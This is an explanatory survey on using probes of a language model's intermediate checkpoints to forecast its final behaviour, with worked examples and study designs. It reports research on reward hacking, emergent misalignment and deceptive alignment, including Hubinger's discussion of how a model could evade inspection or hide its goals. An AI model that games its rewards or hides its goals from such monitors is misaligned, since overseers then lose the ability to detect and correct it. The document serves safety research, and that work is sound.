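# Predicting a model's final behaviour from probes on earlier training checkpoints

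## Checkpoints, probes and the three steps of a prediction

Training a neural network takes many small steps, and developers usually save copies of the network along the way. Researchers have begun to ask whether they can use the internals of an early copy of a language model to predict how the finished model will behave, for example whether it will answer truthfully or cheat on its tasks. A harder question is whether the early copy allows better predictions than the finished model itself. Answering either question requires a few technical ideas and keeping track of which copy a researcher used for each purpose.

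### Weights, activations and checkpoints

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its weights are the function's adjustable numbers, often billions of them. They start out random, and each training step shifts them slightly so that the output better matches the training data or receives a higher reward. Activations are the numbers the model computes, layer by layer, while it processes a particular input. They change with every text, whereas the weights change only during training.

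A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at a given training step. Anyone who loads it can run that version of the model on any text and record its activations.

Training comes in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained in the usual order. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and other documents. It then trains on another 100 billion tokens with more mathematics and code, and on a further 50 or 100 billion that prepare it for long documents. The model is then fine-tuned, which means it is trained further on a smaller and more specific set of data. It first learns to imitate example answers, then to favour the better of two answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers,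 an automatic check or a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The institute released the intermediate checkpoints from all of these stages, which is one reason researchers in this area use its models so often. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints and that outsiders hardly ever see more than one training run of a large model.

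Whether a checkpoint is "early" depends on the length of the training run. A pretraining run can exceed a million steps, while some of the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs in this literature last only a few hundred.

### How to make a probe

A probe is a small classifier, or a fixed direction, used to read a property from a model's activations. The linear version goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached a simple classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. The comparison fits because a probe is trained on the network's activations without changing the network's weights.

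The standard recipe is logistic regression. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used it on pairs of statements that differ only in the words that decide whether they are true. One true statement reads "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and its false twin has "United States Marine Corps" in place of the last three words. They ran each statement through a model, recorded the activations *h* at the last token in one layer, and fitted a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* in

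p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where *p* is the estimated probability that the statement is false and *w·h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up. The fit picks the *w* and *b* that make the known labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family, this probe has 3,584 weights, which is why probes cost so little to run. The choice of layer matters. Across the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, the best layer for reading truth sat between 64 and 80% of the way through the network, and the last layer was never the best.

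The other common recipe needs no fitting procedure at all, only two averages. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built directions for seven traits, honesty and power-seeking among them. For each trait they wrote five instructions that embody it and five that contradict it, and paired every instruction with the same 30 questions. That gave 150 sets of activations on each side. The direction *d* is the difference between the two means, divided by its own length:

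d = (m₊ − m₋) / |m₊ − m₋|.

For example, in a model with only two activations, three honest prompts might produce (3, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 4), with mean (4, 2), and three dishonest prompts might produce (1, −2), (0, −3) and (2, −1), with mean (1, −2). The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new activation of (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. If the same prompt yields (4, 2) at a later checkpoint, the score rises to 4.0, which means the model has moved two units towards the honest side. If it yields (−2, 4) instead, the activations have moved a long way, but the score is still 2.0 because the movement was at right angles to the probe's direction.

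Both recipes assume that the property lies along a straight line in the space of activations, which is often true. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists clear exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. It also describes a case in which the results depended on how the researchers framed the property. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white discs scored only 62 to 75%, while probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99%. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

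A successful probe can also mislead, and the risk is greatest at early checkpoints. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% along the network's random layers. The information was already in the digits, and the random layers happened to put it in a form that a linear classifier could use.

Both methods require the researcher to name the property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time. Each unit corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a feature, which people name by looking at the inputs that activate it. Lee and colleagues mention a feature for words beginning with "w" in a small model, and a well-known one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers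 amplified the bridge feature in Claude, its answers shifted towards the bridge.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three positive cases score 5, 3 and 1, and two negative cases score 2 and 0. The probe orders five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wu and Wei report 1 minus AUROC, so lower is better. Depending on the study, the cases may be statements, test questions or whole checkpoints, and an AUROC for one kind is weak evidence about another. AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, but an alarm threshold of 4 would then flag every case.

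### Fit, reading and outcome

Once a model has many checkpoints, a researcher has to decide which of them to fit the probe on. The researcher can fit the probe once and apply it unchanged to other checkpoints (a frozen probe), or fit it again at each checkpoint (a refitted probe). *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a typical frozen probe, a logistic regression fitted on 1,600 statements in an unmodified model and then applied without changes to fine-tuned versions of that model.

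A frozen probe can stop separating the two groups after further training, even if the groups stay equally far apart. In the two-dimensional example, suppose further training moves the honest mean to (4, −3) and the dishonest mean to (0, 0). The means are still five units apart, but the old direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives both a score of 0. A refitted direction, (0.8, −0.6), separates them as well as the old one did before the further training.

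Something similar happens in real models. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a model through reinforcement learning on code. They used prompts that assign a task to each of several names, and tested whether a probe could recover the task for a given name. The accuracy of a probe frozen on the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, but with refitting at each checkpoint it fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the lost accuracy. These figures do not show whether the remaining loss means that the information itself had faded.

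Researchers therefore need to state three training steps for any claim about prediction: the fit step *s*, at which they fit the probe; the reading step *t*, at which they record the activations; and the outcome step *u*, at which they measure behaviour. With a frozen probe, *s* stays fixed as *t* changes, while a refitted probe is fitted again at each reading step, so *s* = *t*.

Some studies have no *u*. Wu and Wei refitted their truth probe at successive pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, and its error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage. The labels recorded whether each statement was true, so the result describes what a probe can read from the activations and gives no evidence about what the model would go on to write.

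The phrase "an early probe predicts late behaviour" can describe three different experiments. In one, an early probe is applied to late activations, so *s* is early while *t* and *u* are both late. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to estimate from Olmo 3's layers whether the model would answer a given test question correctly. When applied to the last checkpoint, a probe fitted at step 200,000 reached an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.78 for one fitted at step 1,400,000. The early probe therefore held up well, which is useful for anyone who wants to avoid refitting. Their abstract summarises this result as "earlier predicts later", which is easy to misread as a claim about forecasting. The probe needed the last checkpoint's activations, so nobody could have used it at step 200,000 to forecast that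 checkpoint's answers.

Another experiment does the reverse and applies a probe fitted late in training to earlier checkpoints (*s* after *t*). Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, used this method to study reward hacking, which is earning a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. They trained models on programming problems with exploitable tests, computed directions from activations at step 200, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. The direction for reasoning about exploits became readable at around step 96, and sustained hacking began at around step 164. This result helps explain how the hacking developed, but it could not have warned anyone at step 96, because the direction came from the step-200 model, which did not yet exist. The direction might provide a warning in the next run if directions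 carry over from one run to another.

The remaining experiment is a forecast: it uses activations at *t* to predict behaviour at a later point *u*, with a probe that was already available at *t*, whether from the same run or an earlier one. Beigi and colleagues also predicted later behaviour, but from written answers instead of activations. They prompted each checkpoint with questions about fixed pieces of code and had other models grade the answers, and the grades predicted how much hacking there would be 20 steps later. They call these questions "direct probes", but "prompted self-assessment" is a better name because the method reads no activations.

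Even a good forecast from early activations would not show that the early checkpoint is a better place to probe than the final model. Showing that requires comparing two probes that both predict the final model's behaviour, one fitted and read on the early checkpoint and the other fitted and read on the final model. None of the studies above makes this comparison. One might expect the probe on the final model to predict much better, since that model's weights determine what it does.

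### Why look early

The most common reason to predict a model's final behaviour is to intervene while there is still time. A developer who learns early that a run is going wrong can stop it, drop some of the data or change the reward. Nghiem and colleagues intend developers to use their monitor, which takes little compute at each checkpoint, to decide when to run a compute-intensive test of behaviour. Liu and colleagues intend their predictions to help developers rebalance the mixture of training data when a skill lags.

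The other practical reason to use a probe is speed. Liu and colleagues measured 0.78 hours per checkpoint for a round of tests in which the model writes out its answers, and 0.05 hours for the probe. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the probe was about 230 times faster. These time savings come only after the initial work of obtaining labels and fitting the probe.

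Neither purpose requires an early probe to outperform a probe on the final model. During a run the final model does not exist yet, so the early probe should be compared with a behavioural test of the current checkpoint. Once training ends, probing the final model takes just as little compute, so the case for preferring the early probe has to rest on the possibility that training hides or discards information that was once visible.

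Saphra titled her 2023 essay in The Gradient *Interpretability Creationism* to mock the habit of explaining a model from its finished state alone, as if it had no history. She argued that some of what researchers find in a finished model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and advised repeating any analysis on several intermediate checkpoints. She later gave Quanta Magazine an example from image classifiers. Single neurons in these networks often respond to only one class, such as cats, and look essential, but performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training.

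The essay also cites an early result that comes close to a forecast. Lovering and colleagues found in 2021 that how much a feature influences a fine-tuned model's decisions depends on how easily the feature can be extracted after pretraining and on the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later built on this finding. Saphra considered this more informative about fine-tuned performance than probing at the end. It is a real precedent, but the "early" model had already completed pretraining, and the prediction relied on knowledge of the upcoming fine-tuning data as well as on a probe.

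## When an earlier model can reveal more than the final one

An early measurement may be more informative about a model's final behaviour than a late one, because nobody can read a large model's weights completely. The finished model's response to a prompt depends on its weights, the prompt and the random draws that pick each token. Earlier weights matter only because training turned them into the final ones, so someone who could read the final weights completely would learn nothing more from an old checkpoint.

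### What the final weights guarantee

Mutual information makes the argument exact. I(B; W) is the average number of bits by which knowing the weights W reduces uncertainty about the final model's behaviour B. W can be the final weights, W_T, or those of an earlier checkpoint, W_t. This measure only makes sense if the weights vary, as they do across many training runs with different random seeds. If half of those runs end in a model that cheats, there is one bit of uncertainty about any given run, and I(B; W_T) is one bit if the final weights determine whether the model cheats.

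The chain rule of information theory splits the information in both sets of weights in two ways, where the vertical bar means "given":

I(B; W_t, W_T) = I(B; W_T) + I(B; W_t | W_T)

I(B; W_t, W_T) = I(B; W_t) + I(B; W_T | W_t)

The last term in the upper line is zero, because the early weights add nothing once the final weights are known. The last term in the lower line cannot be negative. Setting the two lines equal gives

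I(B; W_t) = I(B; W_T) − I(B; W_T | W_t) ≤ I(B; W_T).

The difference is whatever the final weights would still tell someone who had already read the early ones.

The proof assumes that the early checkpoint affects the measured behaviour B only through the final weights W_T. This would be false if developers chose the test prompts because an early checkpoint failed on them, but that is easy to avoid. The more important limitation is that the inequality compares complete sets of weights, while a probe reduces each model to a score, Z_t for the early checkpoint and Z_T for the final one. Neither score can carry more information about B than the weights it was computed from, so I(B; Z_t) and I(B; Z_T) are both at most I(B; W_T). The proof does not show which of the two is larger.

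Some method of examining the final model must predict its behaviour at least as well as any method of examining an earlier checkpoint, but researchers may not have found it. An early score can predict better than the available late score if the late score has reached its ceiling or if the property is harder to detect in the final model. During training, only early scores are available because the final model doesn't exist yet.

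### When the final measurement has reached its ceiling

A measurement saturates when it gives nearly the same value for every model. Suppose four runs fine-tune the same model on the same mathematics problems, with different settings (the numbers are invented):

| Run | Training accuracy after one epoch | Training accuracy at the end | Final model on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100% | fails |
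| B | 30% | 100% | fails |
| C | 70% | 100% | passes |
| D | 80% | 100% | passes |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Accuracy after one epoch ranks both good runs above both bad ones, so its AUROC is 1 and it provides the full bit of information about the outcome. Accuracy at the end of training has an AUROC of 0.5 and provides no information, because by then all four models have memorised the answers. The final weights still contain the full bit, and a better test of the final models might recover it. For example, their accuracy on reworded training problems might be 25, 35, 70 and 75%.

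Real fine-tuning runs show this pattern. For *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open models Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on worked solutions to mathematics problems, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and the amount of data. Several runs reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training problems but differed widely in accuracy on new ones. The models that did better on new problems had more often reached the right answer with their own solutions before they learned to copy those in the training data.

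To detect copying, the researchers used perplexity, which is close to 1 when a model gives nearly all its probability to each successive token of the training solution. They counted accuracy on a problem only while perplexity was above a threshold *p*, took the highest value so far, and capped it at the current accuracy:

pre-memorisation accuracy at epoch *m* = min(highest accuracy up to *m* while perplexity > *p*, accuracy at *m*).

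Suppose a model's accuracy on one problem over four epochs is 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, while its perplexity falls from 2.0 to 1.6, 1.1 and 1.02. With *p* = 1.3, only the first two epochs count because their perplexity is above *p*. The problem therefore scores 0.6, even though the model always answers it correctly by the fourth epoch.

This number, averaged over the training set, was close to the model's accuracy on the test set. R², the share of the variation in test accuracy that a predictor accounts for, was 0.94 for Llama and 0.97 for Gemma on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it was 0.95 and 0.88. Kang and colleagues also compared measures of the gap between training and test accuracy for Llama on GSM8K. Their own measure had a correlation of 0.98 with the true gap. The correlation was −0.72 for the variance of the gradients, 0.59 for the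 distance the weights had moved, and −0.04 for an estimate based on the model's confidence.

This is the clearest known case of a model's history predicting better than a late measurement, but the measure differs from an early probe. It uses the model's answers instead of its activations, and it draws on every epoch up to the one at which the researchers measured test accuracy, so it is not a forecast from a single early checkpoint. The researchers also chose *p* to best match test accuracy, although a value chosen on one to three runs carried over to other runs with the same model and data.

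The late measurement of training accuracy was also a weak baseline. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues made models trained for six epochs start their answers with a generic phrase such as "We know that". Accuracy on the training problems, which had been almost perfect, dropped sharply, especially on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. The finished models therefore still held much of the information that their training accuracy no longer showed.

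Prakash and Martin (2026) found another late measurement that avoids the ceiling and needs no training or test data. They randomly shuffle the entries of each weight matrix and compare the resulting spectrum with the theoretical spectrum of a purely random matrix. Large outliers appear and grow as a network begins to overfit and its test accuracy falls. When a late measure saturates, a better late measure may solve the problem, so anyone who claims an advantage for early probes should compare them with the best late measure available.

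*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (2026) counts the epochs at which the separation between image classes inside a network changes abruptly. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images, networks with more of these changes ended up less accurate, with correlations of −0.83 or stronger. The study covers three versions of one image-recognition architecture, and the paper does not recommend the count as a predictor when the test data differ from the training data. Like Kang and colleagues' measure, the count summarises a stretch of training, so it is a stronger reason to keep a record of the run than to rely on any one early checkpoint.

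### When the final model hides the property

The final model may also be hard to read because it has learned to evade inspection, which would be more worrying than saturation, a measurement artifact. Evan Hubinger discussed this possibility for deceptive alignment in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other goal. It could evade inspection without knowing how its activations encode its thoughts, by rarely thinking about deception or by committing to behave well until something very unusual happens.

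Hubinger suspected that the only realistic way to detect a deceptive model is to understand how training produced it. With good enough tools, developers could watch the model work out how to evade them before it succeeded. An earlier checkpoint helps only if the model already has the goal or plan at that point but does not yet hide it well. Hubinger also guessed that following a deceptive model through training would be about as hard as inspecting it afterwards.

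A less demanding approach is to look for something that must come before deception. Hubinger called this precursor checking and gave the example of how far ahead a model plans. A model that plans only a step or two ahead seems unlikely to deceive its trainers for the sake of a distant goal. The check works only if the precursor is necessary for deception. Hubinger noted that a long planning horizon may not be, because a model with a short horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so act like one with a long horizon.

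The most direct objection is that the early checkpoint may contain nothing for a probe to find. Hubinger raised a version of this in *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022). A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, but it might still take the chance if it got one. It could behave well under supervision because that is a good general strategy for gaining influence. A probe for plans to deceive would then find nothing early in training or at the end.

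If a probe on an early checkpoint raises an alarm but the final model passes every test, later training may have removed the property, making the alarm false, or taught the model to stop showing it. To tell which happened, researchers need to test the final model in situations where a hidden property would reappear. Hubinger argued that developers who train against deception would have no reason to believe they had removed it rather than made it undetectable. He offered no experiments, and in 2022 he expected nearly all direct attempts to demonstrate deceptive alignment to fail for the time being. His argument is a good reason to save checkpoints, but it is not evidence that probes on them work.

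### When the final model does not exist yet

The reward hacking forecasts described earlier are an example of this case, where an early signal only has to outperform behavioural tests of the current checkpoint.

Some research suggests that much of the outcome of training is settled early. *Leap+Verify* (2026) cites 2020 work by Frankle and colleagues, who trained copies of a network from a shared starting point, each with the later data in a different random order. Copies that split after an early phase of shared training ended in "linearly connected" solutions, meaning that averaging the weights of two finished copies, in any proportion, gives a network that performs about as well as either. So the order of the later data made little difference to the kind of solution they reached. But two language models can perform equally well on average and still behave differently on rare prompts, and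 the result does not cover a change in the data themselves.

Other researchers try to predict the later weights directly. *Leap+Verify* describes a 2023 method from Jang and Han that uses five epochs of weights to predict the next five. With a perfect forecast, developers could run the future model and see what it does. In practice, these methods are meant to speed up training, and they predict only a short way ahead. *Leap+Verify* itself tests each predicted set of weights before accepting it, and makes predictions only in phases when the weights are moving regularly. This makes it less useful as a warning, because developers most want one when the model is about to change abruptly.

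### When a change gives any warning

Whether a warning is possible depends partly on whether the change is gradual or abrupt. *Early Warning Signals for Capabilities During Training* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that introduces a technical paper, borrows this distinction from physics.

Picture the model as a ball in a valley, where height stands for the quantity that training reduces. If something pushes the ball a small distance δ from the bottom, it rolls back at a rate that depends on the curvature *k* of the valley:

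dδ/dt = −kδ, so δ(t) = δ(0)·exp(−kt).

The ball's recovery time is proportional to 1/*k*. In a gradual transition, the valley flattens before the ball moves to a new position, so *k* falls towards zero. If *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, recovery takes ten times as long. Under random pushes of constant strength, such as noise from small batches of training data, the variance of the ball's position also grows tenfold. An observer could measure both effects before the transition.

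In an abrupt transition there are two separate valleys, and the ball jumps when the other one becomes deeper. Both valleys can keep their curvature throughout, and then the jump can't be predicted from recovery times or fluctuations. An exception occurs when the noise is too weak to carry the ball across the ridge. The ball then stays in the old valley until that valley disappears, and the valley floor flattens just beforehand. The post describes another partial exception, in which the new state starts in a small region and then spreads. An observer who detects that region gets some notice, although the transition has in a sense already begun.

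It is unclear whether gradual or abrupt transitions are more common in large models. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proves that a trade-off between prediction error and model complexity produces gradual transitions in networks with one hidden layer and abrupt ones in deeper networks. Language models are deep, but the theorem does not show that they change abruptly during training. It describes how the best solution changes as the penalty on complexity changes, and a training run does not follow the best solution from step to step. According to the LessWrong post, training is also not a thermodynamic process, and the physical terms apply only loosely.

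### Watching losses move together

The post's own proposal starts from the idea that a new skill affects many examples at once. While a model is beginning to acquire one, its losses on those examples should start to rise and fall together, perhaps before the average loss improves. (The loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts it.) The method records the loss ℓ on each of *n* fixed examples at regular intervals and calculates, over a sliding window of training steps, the covariance of every pair:

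C_ij = mean of (ℓ_i − mean of ℓ_i)(ℓ_j − mean of ℓ_j).

The eigenvalues λ of this matrix give the size of the fluctuations along each independent pattern of joint movement. Two numbers summarise them. The "spectral heat capacity" is the variance of the eigenvalues and serves as the alarm. The participation ratio, in its usual form, estimates how many patterns are active:

spectral heat capacity = (1/n) Σ(λ_i − mean of λ)²

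participation ratio = (Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²

If the losses on two examples each have a variance of 1 and fluctuate independently, both eigenvalues are 1, the heat capacity is 0 and the participation ratio is 2. If their covariance rises to 0.9, which can happen without any change in the average loss, the eigenvalues become 1.9 and 0.1. The heat capacity is then 0.81 and the participation ratio about 1.1, so nearly all of the fluctuation follows one pattern.

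The calculation takes little compute because it only requires running the model on the chosen examples. It does not use activations, so it is not a probe in the sense used here, even though the post calls the examples a "probe set". If every fluctuation doubles in size, the formula gives eigenvalues four times as large and a heat capacity sixteen times as large, while the participation ratio stays the same. A change in the learning rate could therefore trigger the warning even if the model has learned no new skill.

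The tests covered simplified linear networks, grokking (discussed below), the formation of induction heads, which are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, and emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow flawed data makes a model behave harmfully much more broadly. *Early Warning Signals for Capabilities During Training* reports that the measure gave early detection in all of these settings, mostly without any tuning. In the linear networks, the transition was abrupt, and the losses began to move together while the network was turning towards the new solution but before it had strengthened that solution. The measure therefore detects a change early but after it has begun, which is still useful if the usual metrics lag behind.

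The researchers already knew about nearly all of these transitions and could locate them independently. Tests of this kind show whether the alarm comes before the change, but not how often it would go off in a run where nothing important happens. A reader of the post asked whether one eigenvalue would also come to dominate when a model learns a skill gradually, in which case the alarm would not distinguish sharp changes from gradual ones. The same reader asked how anyone could choose examples that cover every form of a behaviour like scheming. The post acknowledges that the choice of examples matters, since a change that affects none of them does not show up in the matrix, and that choosing them becomes harder in larger models. The alarm also gives only the time of a change, so developers would still need a probe or a behavioural test to learn what the model had started to do.

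### Hidden progress in small models

Small models trained on artificial tasks show most clearly what happens inside a model before its behaviour changes. The standard example is grokking, in which a network quickly memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly improves. *Deep learning and precipitation reactions*, another LessWrong post, summarises the usual account, in which the network first memorises, then forms a general solution, and finally removes what it no longer needs.

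Steady internal progress can produce a sudden jump in accuracy. Suppose that on a new problem the memorised part of the network pushes towards a wrong answer with strength 3, and the general solution pushes towards the right answer with strength *g*. The network keeps giving the wrong answer as *g* rises from 0 to 1 to 2, then gives the right one once *g* passes 3. Accuracy on new problems doesn't improve until then, while a measurement of *g* shows progress from the start. But measuring *g* requires knowing what the general solution looks like, which researchers usually learn by reverse-engineering a finished network. As with the reward-hacking directions taken from step 200, the measurement could therefore give a warning only in a later run.

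Artificial languages allow a cleaner test, because the researcher knows in advance what a model has to learn. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sentences from an invented grammar. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. In each of three rounds, every symbol splits into two or three others, forming a tree. The model has to predict the last token of the sentence from all the tokens before it. To do this well, it must work out the hidden symbols higher up in the tree.

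The loss fell in distinct steps, and Parley could calculate the levels in advance. At first the models used only the last two visible tokens, which don't determine whether they belong to a group of two or of three. The theory predicts a loss of about 1.21 for this stage. Identifying the group before the last one removes the ambiguity and lowers the predicted loss to about 0.69. The loss drops further as the model identifies larger parts of the tree.

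Parley fitted new probes at four checkpoints and found that each hidden symbol became readable at the stage that required it. In this grammar the hidden symbols are true precursors in Hubinger's sense, because a model cannot reach the later stages without the information they carry. A probe that could establish that such a symbol was missing would rule out the corresponding ability at that checkpoint. The experiment did not measure how long before the drop in loss each symbol became readable, because it used only one checkpoint per stage, at 1,024, 16,384, 262,144 and 2,097,152 steps. A symbol could have become readable long before the drop or only at the same time.

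## How studies test a prediction from an early checkpoint

A study needs closely spaced checkpoints to measure how long before a behaviour a signal appears, and several training runs to show that the signal would appear early again. Parley's experiment lacked closely spaced checkpoints. Researchers have used four designs, which vary the training step, the training run, the share of bad data or the individual example.

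### Four designs

The simplest design follows a single run and records an internal signal and the behaviour at every checkpoint. This shows which appears first, as in Beigi and colleagues' study of reward hacking. The spacing of the checkpoints limits its precision. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested for emergent misalignment at checkpoints saved every 5 steps of 40-step fine-tuning runs, so it could locate the onset only to within 5 steps. A bigger weakness is that many quantities rise during training, and some will rise before the behaviour even though they are unrelated to it.

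Comparing many runs gives stronger evidence. The researcher trains the same model repeatedly with different random seeds or data, probes every run at the same early step, and checks whether the results distinguish the runs that later show the behaviour from those that don't. This is close to what a developer wants to know about a new run, but it requires many complete runs. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) has the kind of data this test needs. It maps the activations of one layer at ten pretraining checkpoints for many seeds, and sorts the seeds by how well the models generalise after fine-tuning. The maps differ markedly from seed to seed early in pretraining and stay different. To turn this into a forecast, a researcher would fit a probe on some seeds and use it to predict how well the others generalise.

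A third design varies the proportion of bad training data and measures only finished models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers and tracked a sparse autoencoder feature they named "toxic persona". The feature's activation rose when only 5% of the data were incorrect, and it was sometimes elevated in models whose sampled answers showed no misalignment. This design can show that an internal measurement is more sensitive than a behavioural test. But a model trained on 5% incorrect data is a finished model, not an early checkpoint of one trained on 100%, so both measurements come from the same training step.

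The last design tests predictions about single examples. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast which training texts a finished model would memorise. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order. They gave a checkpoint the first 32 tokens of a text and counted the text as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. The earliest checkpoint they tested came about 16% of the way through training. For the 12-billion-parameter model, 92% of the texts memorised at that point were also memorised at the end, but these texts made up only half of those the finished model had memorised. That share rose to 81% at a checkpoint 72% of the way through training, and to 92% at one 86% of the way through.

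This is a real forecast, since the reading comes from an early training step and the outcome from a late one, but it relies on the text the model generates instead of its activations. An activation probe would have to improve on it. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on training dynamics, still lists predicting which texts a model will memorise as an open problem.

Single examples easily provide thousands of test cases, but they all come from the same model. A good result therefore supports predictions about other texts in that run but provides little evidence about the next run. Researchers can address this by holding out whole runs. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) does this to test predictions of which problems a new reinforcement learning run will teach a model to solve. The best predictor was the set of problems on which an existing run from a different family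 had improved. It beat the best signal from the starting model in at least 7 of 8 held-out runs for one starting model and 9 of 10 for another. The researchers kept the comparison fair by choosing the starting model's signal without looking at the held-out run.

### The head-to-head comparison, step by step

None of these designs shows whether early activations predict final behaviour better than final activations do. A study that did would need five steps:

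1. Train many runs with the same recipe, and save a checkpoint of each at an early step *t* and at the final step *T*.
2. Measure the final behaviour of every run, and use the same labels for both probes.
3. Set some runs aside as a test set. Use separate runs to choose the layer, the early step and the penalty on large weights.
4. Fit the same type of probe twice, once on activations from *t* and once on activations from *T*, with the same prompts and the same number of labelled runs.
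5. Apply both probes to the test runs, and calculate Δ = AUROC(early) − AUROC(final). Resample whole runs to put an error bar on Δ.

Choosing a probe's layer by its results on the test runs can make a meaningless score look perfect. Suppose three of six test runs end in hacking. There are 20 ways to pick three runs out of six, so a meaningless score has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking the three hacking runs above the others. A researcher who tries 30 layers and keeps the best has a 79% chance of finding at least one perfect score even if every score is meaningless, assuming the layers behave independently. Trying 30 layers at each of 20 early checkpoints gives 600 chances, which makes a perfect score almost certain. Real layers resemble one another, so the true odds are lower, but searching the early checkpoints still gives 20 times as many chances as searching the final one. *A Model Organism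 for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses the right procedure on a related problem. It picks the best layer for each of ten probes on held-out data from the starting model, then keeps that layer fixed when applying the probe to a different model.

Both probes also need to be of the same type, because some types lose more accuracy than others as the model trains further. Liu and colleagues found that their small network stayed accurate on later checkpoints, while the AUROC of a probe made by adding a few trainable weights to the model fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

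### What an early probe has to beat

The simplest baseline is the step number. If hacking increases throughout a run, the step number alone ranks the run's checkpoints correctly, and a probe that only tracks training time would do equally well. Reading the probe at the same step in every run removes this problem, because the step number then can't distinguish the runs.

Training loss also takes no extra work to obtain. To compare it fairly with their seven trait scores, Nghiem and colleagues fitted the same kinds of model to both. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor based on training loss missed 47.0% of dangerous checkpoints, one based on the overall size of the change in activations missed 24.0%, and the best version of the trait monitor missed 1.8%.

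A harder baseline is the behaviour of the early checkpoint itself. A run that already hacks a little at step 100 may well hack a lot at step 200, and researchers can see that without a probe. Beigi and colleagues allowed for this by comparing checkpoints with similar current rates of hacking. But this comparison is fair only if the behavioural test has enough samples. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that a test with 36 samples has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points when accuracy is near one half. With 500 samples, the margin is 4.4 points. A small test can also miss rare behaviour entirely. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its answers, a test with 36 samples will contain no bad answers 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time for 500 samples. A probe can therefore seem to give an early warning just because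 the researchers sampled too few answers.

The last baseline is an ordinary evaluation of the final model. It needs different prompts and samples from the evaluation that defines the outcome, because otherwise it would predict the outcome perfectly. If an early probe beats a probe on the final model but predicts less well than asking the final model 50 questions, it would be interesting for the theory of training but of little use to a developer whose run has finished.

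### Where the labels come from

An early checkpoint rarely shows the behaviour of interest, so researchers usually can't fit a probe on the checkpoint's good and bad answers and have to get the probe's direction from another source.

A probe can be built from contrasting prompts, such as those Nghiem and colleagues gave the starting model. This method uses no information from later in training, but a model may represent an instruction to be unsafe differently from a tendency it has picked up in training.

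Another source is an earlier run in which the behaviour did appear. Nghiem and colleagues also used earlier runs, because seven trait scores alone don't give a rate of misalignment. They learned the relationship between the scores and the rate from 48 runs on four datasets and applied it to runs on three others. This works best when all the runs start from the same model, because their activations then begin in the same coordinates. Pretraining runs with different seeds share no starting point, and the maps in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* differ so much between seeds that a direction from one pretraining run may mean nothing in another.

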